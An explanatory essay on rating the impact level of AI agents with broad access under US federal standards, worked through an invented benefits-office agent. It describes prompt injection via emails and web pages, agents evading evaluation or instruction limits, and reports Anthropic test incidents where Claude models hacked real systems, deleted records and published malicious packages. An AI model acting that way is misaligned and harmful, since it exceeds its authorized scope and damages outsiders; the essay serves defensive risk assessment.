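# Categorizing the Impact Level of AI Agents with Broad Access

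## What an impact level is and why AI agents are hard to place

An impact level is a rating, usually low, moderate or high, of the harm that would follow if a computer system failed, leaked data or was misused. Organizations use these ratings to decide how strictly to control each system, and US federal agencies have used the same three levels since 2004. An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions. Agents are harder to rate because the harm they could do depends on the mailboxes, databases and payment systems their owners have connected to them, as well as on the model.

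Categorization, the act of assigning the level, comes early because an agency with several hundred systems cannot study each one in depth before deciding how much scrutiny it needs. The agency instead sorts them using a few facts, and the result determines which safeguards, reviews and approvals apply. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write a standard for categorizing federal systems, guidance on what belongs in each category, and minimum security requirements for each. NIST published the categorization standard as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199. Anyone who knows a system's category can look up the minimum requirements its owner must meet without knowing how the system works.

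Federal rules on the use of AI follow the same logic. The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), requires agencies to test a "high-impact" use of AI before deployment, assess its impact in writing, continue monitoring it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The people it affects should also be able to appeal. These requirements apply only to high-impact uses, and an agency that cannot meet them must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing.

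The choice of impact level is therefore worth arguing over. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, took the view in August that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that brings extra scrutiny. If so, an agency has less work to do before it can use the same software. A system rated too low goes live without the tests that might have exposed its faults, while an organization that rates everything high to be safe no longer distinguishes the systems that need extra scrutiny from those that don't.

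### Chatbots, agents and tools

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed how researchers define and test agents, and found that they use the word for systems ranging from one that calls a tool to one that pursues an objective over many steps or adapts its behaviour over time. The companies that build agents also define them differently. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes the customer's experience, while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model or a script directs the process.

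For rating harm, a definition that names the parts is more useful. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) has one: at least one generative AI model, plus software that equips the model with tools for taking "a range of discretionary actions". In plainer words, an AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read data or to change something outside itself, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email. (US federal documents may now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI, because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to switch, but, as Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*, the order keeps the existing legal definition and so covers the same systems.)

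A company might have two AI systems. The first is a chatbot that answers employees' questions from one set of documents, such as the travel rules. It can give a wrong answer or show a passage to someone who shouldn't see it. These harms are real, but the document set limits them, and a person reads the answer before anything else happens.

The second system reads incoming mail, queries the customer database and changes records. When a customer writes that she has moved, the agent finds her account, enters the new address and replies to thank her. If a thief writes in her name, the agent carries out the same steps, and her next bank card goes to the thief's address without any employee having read the message. The thief doesn't even need a plausible lie, because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. An outsider can therefore hide instructions in the text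 of a message, which security specialists call prompt injection.

NIST made the same distinction when it limited its 2026 request to systems whose actions make persistent changes outside themselves. The request excluded chatbots and document-retrieval systems that do not act autonomously. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project to adapt existing security controls to AI, also lists generative AI, single agents and groups of cooperating agents as separate cases.

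Broad access increases the potential harm further. An agent has broad access when it can read from or act on several data sources or systems that each already had their own rating. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an invented but ordinary case. A company has an agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Later, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker rewrites contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent.

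The minor tool in that story counted as low-risk, and by itself it probably was, but what it was attached to made it dangerous. The six agencies conclude that organizations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is sound, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are low-risk, which is the same categorization problem. Some organizations have not waited for an answer, and the agencies note at the start of the same guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

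### What the existing approaches rate

Someone who has to place an agent today can borrow from three established approaches, and they differ in what they rate.

FIPS 199 rates information, and under its high-water mark rule a system takes the highest rating among the kinds of information it holds. The budget office's memo rates a use by whether the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Frontier-model thresholds rate a model, or its developer, by training compute, revenue or tested capability. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a recent American example, a voluntary framework under which the National Security Agency is to use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as "frontier".

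Nobody designed these to rate permissions that can change from one week to the next. The problem shows when the same model is given two different jobs. In the first, it has read-only search over a company's supplier files. In the second, it can also pay suppliers from the company's account. The first job could at worst lead to a leak or a misleading answer, while the second could also empty the account.

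A frontier threshold does not distinguish these jobs, because both use the same model. Rating the supplier files does not distinguish them either, because the files are also the same. The rating may rise if the assessor also counts the records behind the payment tool as part of the system, but it is unclear whether to count them. NIST faced a version of this problem in 2004, when it acknowledged in a footnote to the standard that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings. It left them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the ratings of the information already give a suitable worst case. That shortcut was reasonable for a payroll system whose programs did only what their programmers had written, but it is weaker for an agent, which chooses which of its permissions to use and in what order.

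The budget office's test comes closer, because it covers actions as well as decisions. But it starts from the purpose of a use and the people it affects, and an agency could honestly describe both jobs as "help with supplier accounts". A payment for office chairs probably doesn't affect anyone's rights or safety. A disability benefit payment does, even if the agent makes it with the same tool and the same kind of permission. The memo requires reassessment after a significant modification, and a new payment tool might well count as one, but that requirement is part of the impact assessment, which only high-impact uses need.

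The three approaches are still useful. An agent that reads medical files can do great harm by leaking them, even if it can't change any records, and a rating of the information accounts for this risk. But an agent's risk can change between ratings. An administrator can add a payment tool in an afternoon without a new model, new data or a new stated purpose, so nothing that the three approaches rate has obviously changed. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce."

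### Severity and likelihood

NIST's three levels measure how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone sees what they should not), integrity (someone alters or destroys information without authority) or availability (people cannot reach what they need). The impact is low if the organization can still do its main work, though noticeably less well, and any financial loss or harm to people is minor. It is moderate if the damage is significant but does not include death or life-threatening injury. It is high if the organization can no longer perform one or more of its main functions, if the financial loss is major, or if people could die. NIST did not define "minor" and "major" as sums of money. It told each organization to apply the definitions in its own context, which is the right approach because a loss that a ministry would hardly notice could close a small charity.

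All of these definitions assume that the loss has already happened. The organization considers its probability later, when it combines the category with what it knows about threats and weaknesses to judge the risk. If two agents have the same authority to pay suppliers, but one makes a mistake every week and the other once in ten years, they have the same impact level, though the first is much riskier.

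Basing an agent's impact level on severity rather than likelihood can mean putting heavy safeguards around something that almost never goes wrong. The main justification is that likelihood is much harder to estimate reliably for agents. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Likelihood estimates also go out of date with every new version of the model and every new technique that attackers learn. Severity estimates last longer because they change mainly when the agent's permissions, data or setting change, which an organization can check. Likelihood still matters when the organization decides how to spend its effort beyond the minimum safeguards.

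Impact is not completely separate from probability. NIST defines impact levels by the effect a loss "could be expected to" have, which means the harm a sensible person would foresee rather than the worst anyone could imagine. This requires raters to consider probability a little, and two careful raters may give it different weight.

Agents also make it harder to say what counts as a loss. Under the 2004 definition, integrity is lost when someone modifies information without authorization. If an agent with authority to make payments sends money to the wrong firm, it is unclear whether that counts, because someone authorized the agent but nobody authorized that payment. In its 2026 request, NIST leaned towards a broader reading that would include such errors. It listed the behaviour of uncompromised models, such as pursuing the wrong objective, among the threats to confidentiality, integrity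 and availability. A rating that considered only outside attackers would miss these failures, which make up much of what can go wrong with an agent and may be more likely than attacks.

### Before safeguards and after them

Two honest raters can rate the same agent differently if only one of them counts its protections. Suppose a manager must approve every payment the agent proposes. A rater who counts the approval step would see the agent as fairly harmless, while one who doesn't would see an agent that can empty the account.

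The level that decides which safeguards apply has to be the impact before safeguards, because otherwise the reasoning is circular. The agent would rate low because a manager approves its payments, but a low rating would not require that approval. Someone would then remove the step to save time, leaving a dangerous agent with a low rating. The Executive Office of the President's memo avoids this because a use can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The impact that remains after safeguards matters later, when deciding whether to go ahead. For high-impact uses, the memo gives that decision to a named person, who signs to accept the risk after a reviewer from outside the development team has commented on the assessment.

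There is some dispute about what counts as a safeguard. If the company removes the payment tool, the agent no longer has the authority to pay, and its rating before safeguards should fall. If the company instead writes "never pay more than $500" into the agent's instructions, the agent still has the authority to pay more, and the six agencies note that agents may bypass such instructions in pursuit of their objectives. A $500 limit that the bank enforces falls between these cases. The agent cannot bypass it, which is a reason to treat the limit as part of what the agent is able to do. But an administrator could raise the limit with one telephone call, and a rating that relied on it would then no longer be valid.

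## Listing what the agent can reach and do

Categorization starts with an inventory of what the agent can read, what it can change, and which accounts and keys it uses, because an assessor can't rate a payment tool without knowing that the agent has one. The assessor defines the system's boundary, fills in the list, marks the inputs that outsiders can write, and then checks the list against what the agent can do in practice.

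There is still little official help with this work. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on it for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds and documents example security systems. Their draft outlines the project's scope, the standards it might apply and possible uses. Among other open questions, they ask readers how to hold an agent to "least privilege", the fewest permissions that still let it do its job, when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported over 600 formal responses. NCCoE still invites comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now has a summary of those received but not yet the planned practice guide.

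### An invented agent in a benefits office

The following agent is invented, and so are its numbers. A federal benefits office uses it to answer claimants and correct their records. It reads four sources:

1. public regulations on who qualifies for benefits
2. a staff mailbox that accepts mail from anyone outside the office
3. fraud-investigation notes, which name informants by case number only
4. a database that links 400,000 case numbers to names and addresses

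The agent can send email, edit claimants' records and queue payments. The payment system limits it to 200 payments a day of up to $5,000 each. Staff approve the payments, but nobody approves the emails or edits. To keep the example simple, the agent has its own account, keeps no memory between cases and cannot start other agents.

Each permission has an ordinary reason. The agent can change addresses because claimants move, and it can issue payments because the office sometimes underpays people and owes them the difference. It can read the fraud notes so that it doesn't pay a claim that an investigator is still examining.

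### Where the system ends

NIST's glossary entry *system boundary* defines the boundary as all the components that an official is to authorize for operation, excluding connected systems that have their own authorization. Organizations have some freedom in drawing this boundary. According to Rise8's *Policy*, which reproduces parts of NIST's risk management framework, the elements inside a boundary are generally under the same direct management, but that is only one of several considerations.

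On a strict reading, the benefits agent's boundary contains only the AI model, its instructions and the software that runs it, because the database, mailbox and payment system probably have their own managers and authorizations. An assessor who looked only inside that boundary would find no records or money, and might well rate the agent's impact low. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that examining components in isolation misses how agents fail, because safety depends on how the model, tools and data interact. In one of their examples, a tool fetches a web page containing a hidden instruction to transfer money, and the agent obeys. An assessor could examine the model and the payment system separately without noticing that risk.

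The assessor could instead put every connected system inside the boundary. That would expose the danger, but it would also make the agent's manager responsible for a payment system that another team runs. An agency with twenty agents connected to one database would have to assess the database twenty times.

A better arrangement leaves separately authorized systems outside the boundary but lists every permission the agent has on them. The payments team is still responsible for the payment system, and the agent's manager is responsible for the agent's ability to queue 200 payments a day in it. Allowing fewer connections also makes the boundary easier to draw. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of the drug company MSD, which by default confines the agents in its vendors' software to each vendor's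 own products.

### Filling in the list

For each source and tool, the assessor records whether the agent can only read or can also write, and whether the system belongs to the organization or to someone else. This is usually quick, because most tools do one thing. It is much harder for "computer use" agents, which work by clicking and typing on a screen. As IMDA points out, they can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser. A list of tools would have only one entry, so the assessor has to list what the computer's logged-in accounts can open.

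Credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that the agent presents to other systems, need their own entries even when the tools look harmless, because they often give access to more than the tool uses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post drawing on the responses to the NCCoE draft, warns that API keys, which let one program call another, give broad access to a service and work for anyone who holds them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an email assistant that can write to any inbox. If the benefits agent's mail key opened every mailbox in the office, the entry "one staff mailbox" would be wrong, even if the agent had never looked at another.

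Lasting memory belongs on the list of sources because something the agent read in one claimant's case could appear in its reply to another claimant. Sub-agents, which some agents create to handle part of a job, belong there too, along with whatever they can reach. Sub-agents can also multiply a limit. If the limit of 200 payments a day applied to each agent separately, an agent with four sub-agents could queue 1,000.

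The assessor then marks every source that outsiders can write to, since prompt injection can arrive through any of them. In the benefits office, outsiders write directly only to the mailbox. But when a claimant emails a correction, the agent copies the claimant's words into a record, which it may read again months later. The database therefore needs a mark too, and so do the fraud notes if investigators paste in letters from the public. IMDA recommends "taint tracing", which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that the organization can consider this when deciding what the agent may do.

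### Twelve access paths and a daily ceiling

An access path is a route from one source the agent reads to one action it can take. With four sources and three actions, the benefits agent has 4 × 3 = 12 paths. The table gives one plausible failure for each.

| Source | Send email | Edit records | Queue payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulations | Gives a claimant wrong advice | Changes a record under a misread rule | Pays someone who doesn't qualify |
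| Staff mailbox | Discusses a case with an impostor | Enters an impostor's address | Pays an impostor |
| Fraud notes | Reveals an informant's case number | Copies a suspicion into an ordinary record | Pays a claim under investigation |
| Database | Sends names and addresses to a stranger | Overwrites the wrong person's record | Pays the wrong person |

Several of these paths are not part of the agent's job. The agent doesn't need to email fraud notes to anyone to answer a claimant's question, so an assessor working from the job description would probably leave that path out. But the agent could still email them, because it can read the notes and send mail without approval. Pairing every source with every action is crude, but it catches paths that nobody intended. It also shows how many paths a new connection would add, which is three for a fifth source and four for a fourth action.

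The count of twelve routes treats each source separately, but the agent can join the notes to the database and identify the informants by name. An attacker might also email the agent an instruction to retrieve information from the database. The twelve routes therefore don't include every way the agent could do harm.

The agent can queue at most 200 payments of $5,000 a day, or $1 million in total. The daily limit matters more than the $5,000 limit, because the agent could split a $50,000 payment into ten smaller ones. Staff approval doesn't lower this maximum, because the rating describes the impact before safeguards. Approval may also be a weak check, since one employee reviewing 200 payments in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

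### Maximum permissions or usual ones

Suppose the agent queues 20 payments averaging $250 on an ordinary day, for a total of $5,000. The $1 million ceiling is 200 times that. The agent's manager could fairly object that a rating based on the ceiling is based on a daily total the office has never seen. NIST's definition of impact partly supports this objection because it covers only foreseeable harm.

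The impact rating should start from the most that the agent's permissions allow it to do. The agent's usual behaviour reflects the usual requests, and it doesn't limit what the agent can do when it gets an unusual one. NIST notes that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data in pursuit of a goal, with results that include deleting entire datasets. Permissions are also easier to verify than a prediction about behaviour.

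Records of normal use still help the office find permissions it can remove. If the agent never needs more than 40 payments a day, the payments team can lower the limit to 40, and the ceiling falls to $200,000. This also partly answers the question about least privilege. The office can't predict everything the agent will need, but it can start with narrow permissions and widen them when the work requires it, much as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

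### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can work under an employee's login or its own account. With an employee's login it can reach whatever that employee can reach, so the inventory changes whenever a different person uses the agent. NIST warns that the agent can also impersonate the user. If the records show that an address was changed from a caseworker's account, an investigator can't tell whether the caseworker or the agent did it. Booth and colleagues therefore want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own identity and keys.

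A separate account creates a different problem, because the agent may have more authority than the person asking. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the fraud notes could ask the agent to summarize them. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. IMDA recommends giving the agent its own identity, preventing people from granting it permissions beyond their own, and recording whether it acted independently or on someone's behalf.

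That works well when a known employee makes the request, but the benefits agent gets most of its requests by email, and claimants have no permissions in the office's systems for the agent to use. The office could create some, for example by letting the agent open only one case per conversation, but it would still have to verify that the writer was the claimant. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. Until the office enforces such a limit, the inventory has to list everything the agent's account can reach, whoever sends the request.

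### Granted and effective access

Everything on the list so far could have come from documents. Granted access is what the organization has officially permitted the agent to reach. The agent's effective access, which is what it can actually reach, can differ from this without anyone having decided that it should.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that inherit roles nobody meant to give them, and systems that keep relying on outdated approvals because they check permissions only at startup. According to NIST, an agent may also find orphaned credentials, which are keys or passwords that nobody manages any more, and use them to gain further access.

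A small difference in permissions can greatly change the harm an agent could do. Suppose the role that lets the benefits agent correct addresses also let it change the bank account that receives a claimant's monthly benefit. The agent could then divert money without queuing any payments. The $1 million ceiling would no longer apply, and the staff who approve the agent's payments would see nothing unusual. The invented agent doesn't have this permission, but an assessor would know that only by checking the role itself.

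To check the agent's access, the assessor reads its permissions from the systems that enforce them instead of from the design documents, and then someone uses the agent's account to try actions that should fail. IMDA recommends such attempts before deploying OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that is permissive by default. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to periodically compare their list of agents with the agents that are running. Where granted and effective access differ, the rating should cover both until someone resolves the difference, because a permission that doesn't work today may work after the next software update.

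### Four incidents behind a wrong entry

Anthropic's tests of its Claude models show what can happen when nobody makes this comparison. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents, three disclosed on 30 July and the last on 9 September. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Each test asked a model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic and its partner believed this too, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

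The models broke into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into unrelated organizations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

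On paper, these agents could reach nothing of value, so an impact rating based on granted access would have been low. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". It also acknowledges that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner.

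Finding the damage afterwards took far more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so it did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

The models' judgment contributed to the incidents along with the wrong entry. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September it had revised this explanation and thought that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A better inventory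 would not have corrected the models' judgment, though Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would cause such harm, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents are much stronger evidence that an inventory needs testing, since two companies that specialize in this work relied on a false statement about what their agents could reach.

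A correct inventory does not prevent harm by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. Because the institute knew about the connection, an assessor could have included harm to outsiders in the rating beforehand. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

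## Rating the data by the high-water mark

Once the benefits office has its inventory, it can rate the agent, starting with the information, as federal agencies must. Under the high-water mark rule, the highest rating sets the overall level. NIST's FIPS 199 covers the ratings, and its FIPS 200, *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), explains how to reduce them to one level and which safeguards that level requires. Both standards are mandatory and by law can't be waived, but they don't apply to classified information or to national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons.

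### Three ratings for each information type

An information type is a class of information, such as payment records, that an agency rates as a unit. The agency rates it separately for each of the three security objectives (confidentiality, integrity and availability), because losing one can do much more harm than losing another. For example, a published rule on who qualifies for benefits doesn't need confidentiality, but it does need integrity, because if someone alters the office's copy, staff may turn away people who qualify.

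The FIPS 199 definitions of low, moderate and high cover several kinds of damage, and any one kind is enough to set the rating. A leak that costs an agency no money but could get an informant killed therefore rates high. NIST adds in a footnote that harm to people can include the loss of privacy they are legally entitled to.

An information type, such as the text of a public website, can also be rated "not applicable", but only for confidentiality. A whole system always gets at least a low rating on all three objectives, because even a system full of public documents has passwords and settings to protect.

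### Two maximums

To write the method as formulas, put the ratings in order from not applicable, the lowest, through low and moderate to high. Suppose a system handles n information types, and let C₁ be the confidentiality rating of the first, I₁ its integrity rating and A₁ its availability rating. The first step, from FIPS 199, finds the highest value for each objective:

C = max(low, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

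I = max(low, I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ)

A = max(low, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

The "low" inside each bracket is the minimum for a whole system. The second step, from FIPS 200, takes the highest of the three results:

Impact level = max(C, I, A)

One of NIST's examples is a control system at a power plant that supplies a military installation. For confidentiality, integrity and availability, its sensor readings are rated not applicable, high, high, and its routine office records low, low, low, so the first step gives low, high, high. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach could disclose information about the control system itself. The second step makes the whole system high-impact.

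The level determines which set of security controls, called a baseline, the agency must start from. Each level has its own baseline, and the controls cover seventeen areas, including access control and contingency planning. The agency can then tailor the baseline to its circumstances, but only as NIST's guidance allows and with the approval of its senior officials.

### Provisional ratings and how agencies adjust them

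The formulas are easy to apply, so most of the work is choosing the ratings. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008), known as SP 800-60, divides the process into four steps. The agency identifies its information types, looks up a provisional rating for each, adjusts those ratings to its situation, and calculates the system's category.

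The provisional ratings are in a second volume, in which Stine and colleagues catalogued more than 170 types of government information, including retirement and disability benefits, payments, and criminal investigation. The benefits office would therefore have a provisional rating for most of the information its agent handles. Any type that isn't in the catalogue gets its first rating directly from the definitions in FIPS 199.

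Adjustment matters because the same information can do different amounts of harm in different places and at different times. A contract's details might have moderate confidentiality while it is running and low confidentiality after it ends. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a draft revision of SP 800-60, gives a starker example of three lists of names, addresses and phone numbers: one of newsletter subscribers, one of applicants for retirement benefits, and one of undercover police officers. An assessor who looked only at the column headings would rate all three the same.

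The sample worksheet in SP 800-60 shows how large an adjustment can be. The power plant's energy data has a provisional rating of low for all three objectives, but its final ratings are moderate for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. Integrity rises by two levels because false information could lead the system to take the wrong control actions, such as switching power on the grid. This example is especially useful for rating an agent because it lets the assessor consider what a system will do with its information as well as what the information contains.

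Agencies must document each adjustment and their reasons for it. Stine and colleagues warn that rating the impact too high wastes security resources, while rating it too low puts important operations at risk. They, too, generally rate the impact before accounting for safeguards.

### The benefits agent comes out moderate

The ratings below are illustrative, and another office could defend different ones.

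| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulations | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Staff mailbox | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Fraud notes | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Claimant records | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Payment instructions | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Highest value | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The first step gives moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and the second gives moderate overall. The confidentiality ratings for the mailbox and the claimant records follow the guide's advice that personal information should generally rate moderate. Availability is low throughout because staff can answer letters and correct records themselves if the agent is offline for a day.

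The table includes payment instructions because the agent writes them, even though they are not one of its four sources. SP 800-60 tells agencies to list the information a system outputs as well as what it takes in and stores, so an assessor can account for an action such as a payment using a method designed for data.

Two of the ratings could be challenged. A moderate integrity rating for payment instructions means that the office considers its worst foreseeable loss "significant" but not "major". But the agent can queue up to $1 million a day, which a small office might well consider major. That would raise the integrity rating, and therefore the rating of the whole system, to high. The fraud notes are rated moderate for confidentiality because they name informants only by case number. If they named people, they might deserve the high rating that NIST gives "extremely sensitive investigative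 information" in one of its examples. The agent can still find the names in the database. Security specialists call this problem aggregation, and the calculation doesn't account for it because each information type is rated separately.

### Reasons to take the highest value

Taking the highest value is simple, and two people who agree on the table will always get the same result. It is also cautious, because a safe source can't make up for a dangerous one, as it could in an average. Suppose low counts as 1 and high as 3, and a system has one file rated high and nine rated low. The average is 1.2, which rounds to low, and the owner could bring it down further by adding more harmless files. Under the high-water mark, adding a source can raise the level but never lower it.

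NIST justifies the second step by arguing that the three objectives depend on one another. FIPS 200 states that "in most cases" a compromise of one objective ultimately affects the others. This is plausible for the benefits agent. An impostor could use details from a leaked case file to sound like the claimant and get the agent to change the claimant's address, so a loss of confidentiality can become a loss of integrity. The claim is less plausible for availability, since taking the regulations offline for an afternoon doesn't reveal anything confidential. NIST offers no evidence for "most cases", and an agency that has found no such dependency in its own system has some reason to doubt that one label is enough.

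The rule is hard to game once the table is complete, but an owner who wants a lower level can still manipulate the table by leaving out an information type, arguing a provisional rating down, or drawing the system's boundary so narrowly that it contains no records. SP 800-60 recommends that each agency set up a formal process to check its system ratings against each other. This should help catch ratings that were argued down, because an unusually low rating stands out beside those of similar systems. It helps less with missing entries, which is another reason to test the inventory against the agent's real access.

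### What a single label leaves out

If the office disconnected the agent from everything except the public regulations and the mailbox, the ratings would fall to moderate, low and low, but the impact level would still be moderate. By this measure, an agent that can only read and answer mail is at the same level as one that can also edit 400,000 people's records and queue $1 million in payments.

Both agents could do serious harm, so the label isn't wrong for either, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether to disconnect the database. It also does little to discourage connecting more data. Once the mailbox has made the agent moderate, connecting ten more sources with moderate ratings doesn't raise its level or its baseline.

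Many AI agents in government will rate at least moderate because of the data they read. NIST's 2024 draft quotes guidance that agencies should protect controlled unclassified information at no less than moderate confidentiality. This broad class covers information that isn't classified but that agencies must still protect, for example for privacy or law enforcement reasons. It probably includes claimant records and fraud notes. If so, an agent that reads them is at least moderate, whatever actions it can take.

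The single label also doesn't show which objective determined it. Three objectives with three possible values give 27 combinations, which the second step reduces to three labels. Only one combination is low, seven are moderate and nineteen are high. The combinations are not equally common in practice, but "moderate" can describe a system whose only serious danger is a leak, or one whose only serious danger is an outage. The label also determines the starting set of controls. The benefits agent is rated low for availability, yet the office has to start from the full moderate baseline, including its contingency-planning controls, and justify each control it removes.

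The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets the equivalent rules for intelligence and military systems, decided against the single label. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the highest value for each objective but does not combine the three values into one, so a system's category is a code such as M-M-H. According to CNSS, keeping three values lets an agency choose its controls more specifically and do less tailoring afterwards. It also makes the rulebook longer, because CNSS had to mark which objectives each control serves, in twenty tables of controls.

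Under this rule the benefits agent would be M-M-L. If the office decided that a $1 million loss was major, the agent would become M-H-L, and only the controls that protect integrity would move to the high baseline. Under FIPS 200, the same decision would raise the starting point for all the controls.

CNSS also has two rules that limit manipulation of the ratings. The owner of each information type sets its impact level, so the team that runs a system can't lower the rating of someone else's data. And an agency may not change a category because its managers want stricter or looser controls. It has to argue for those changes openly when it tailors the controls. Both rules would suit agents, which often read data from several owners and whose sponsors usually want to deploy them quickly.

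A civilian agency can't use CNSS's rule in place of FIPS 200, but it should still record all three values, which adds only one line to the agent's file. FIPS 199 already requires the agency to determine these values, and it permits agencies to develop "additional security designators" of their own.

Three values are still not enough to describe an agent's permissions. Suppose the benefits agent kept all its sources but lost the ability to edit records or queue payments. The claimant records would still be rated moderate for integrity, because that rating describes how much harm a false record would do, whether or not this agent can create one. The read-only agent would therefore still be rated M-M-L.

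### Harm done with valid credentials

Suppose the benefits agent uses its valid credentials to enter an impostor's address in a claimant's record, one of the failures listed in the inventory. The office deliberately gave the agent the permission it used. The edit is an "unauthorized modification", and so a loss of integrity, if "unauthorized" describes the change, but not if it describes the account.

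On the narrow reading, a change is authorized if the account that made it had permission. Parts of FIPS 200 support this reading. FIPS 200 defines a user as an "individual or system process authorized to access an information system", which fits the agent, and requires agencies to limit users to the "types of transactions and functions" that they may carry out. Correcting addresses is one of the agent's functions. The narrow reading is also practical, because an investigator can determine whether a change was authorized by looking up the account's permissions.

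On the broad reading, authorization applies to each particular change. The office authorized the agent to enter corrections that come from claimants, but this one didn't come from a claimant. The statute favours the broad reading. Congress defined integrity as guarding against "improper" modification or destruction, and expressly included authenticity. NIST quotes that definition in FIPS 199 directly above its own narrower wording. An address supplied by an impostor is neither proper nor authentic, whichever account entered it. Stine and colleagues also lean toward the broad reading, warning in their discussion of integrity that "malicious use of write access" can do enormous harm. A malicious user may have obtained that access legitimately.

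Two other definitions in FIPS 200 can each support either side. "Adequate security" covers the "loss, misuse, or unauthorized access to or modification of information", so the misuse of a valid permission is a security concern. But NIST is unlikely to have listed misuse separately if it were just a form of unauthorized modification. An "incident" is an event that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability, or one that violates a security or acceptable-use policy. The impostor's edit could therefore be an incident without being a loss of integrity.

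Stine and colleagues set a precedent for confidentiality when they wrote that privacy law makes it necessary to broaden "unauthorized disclosure" to include any access, use or sharing among federal agencies that privacy laws and policies prohibit. On that approach, a valid login doesn't make a prohibited use authorized. They wrote no matching passage for integrity, probably because nobody in 2008 saw the need when ordinary office software did not choose which records to change. A narrow reader could still take the omission as deliberate.

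The broad reading is better, mainly because NIST wrote the standard to carry out the statute. But the choice of reading affects the agent's impact level less often than one might expect, because an impact rating measures how much harm would follow if a record were wrong. A claimant whose address is wrong suffers the same harm whether the agent changed it or an intruder with a stolen password did, so the integrity impact of the claimant records is moderate on both readings.

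The choice matters more when the office selects its controls. An office that took the narrow reading might spend its money on stronger logins, which do nothing about an agent that logs in properly. An office that took the broad reading would also have to check that each request came from the claimant.

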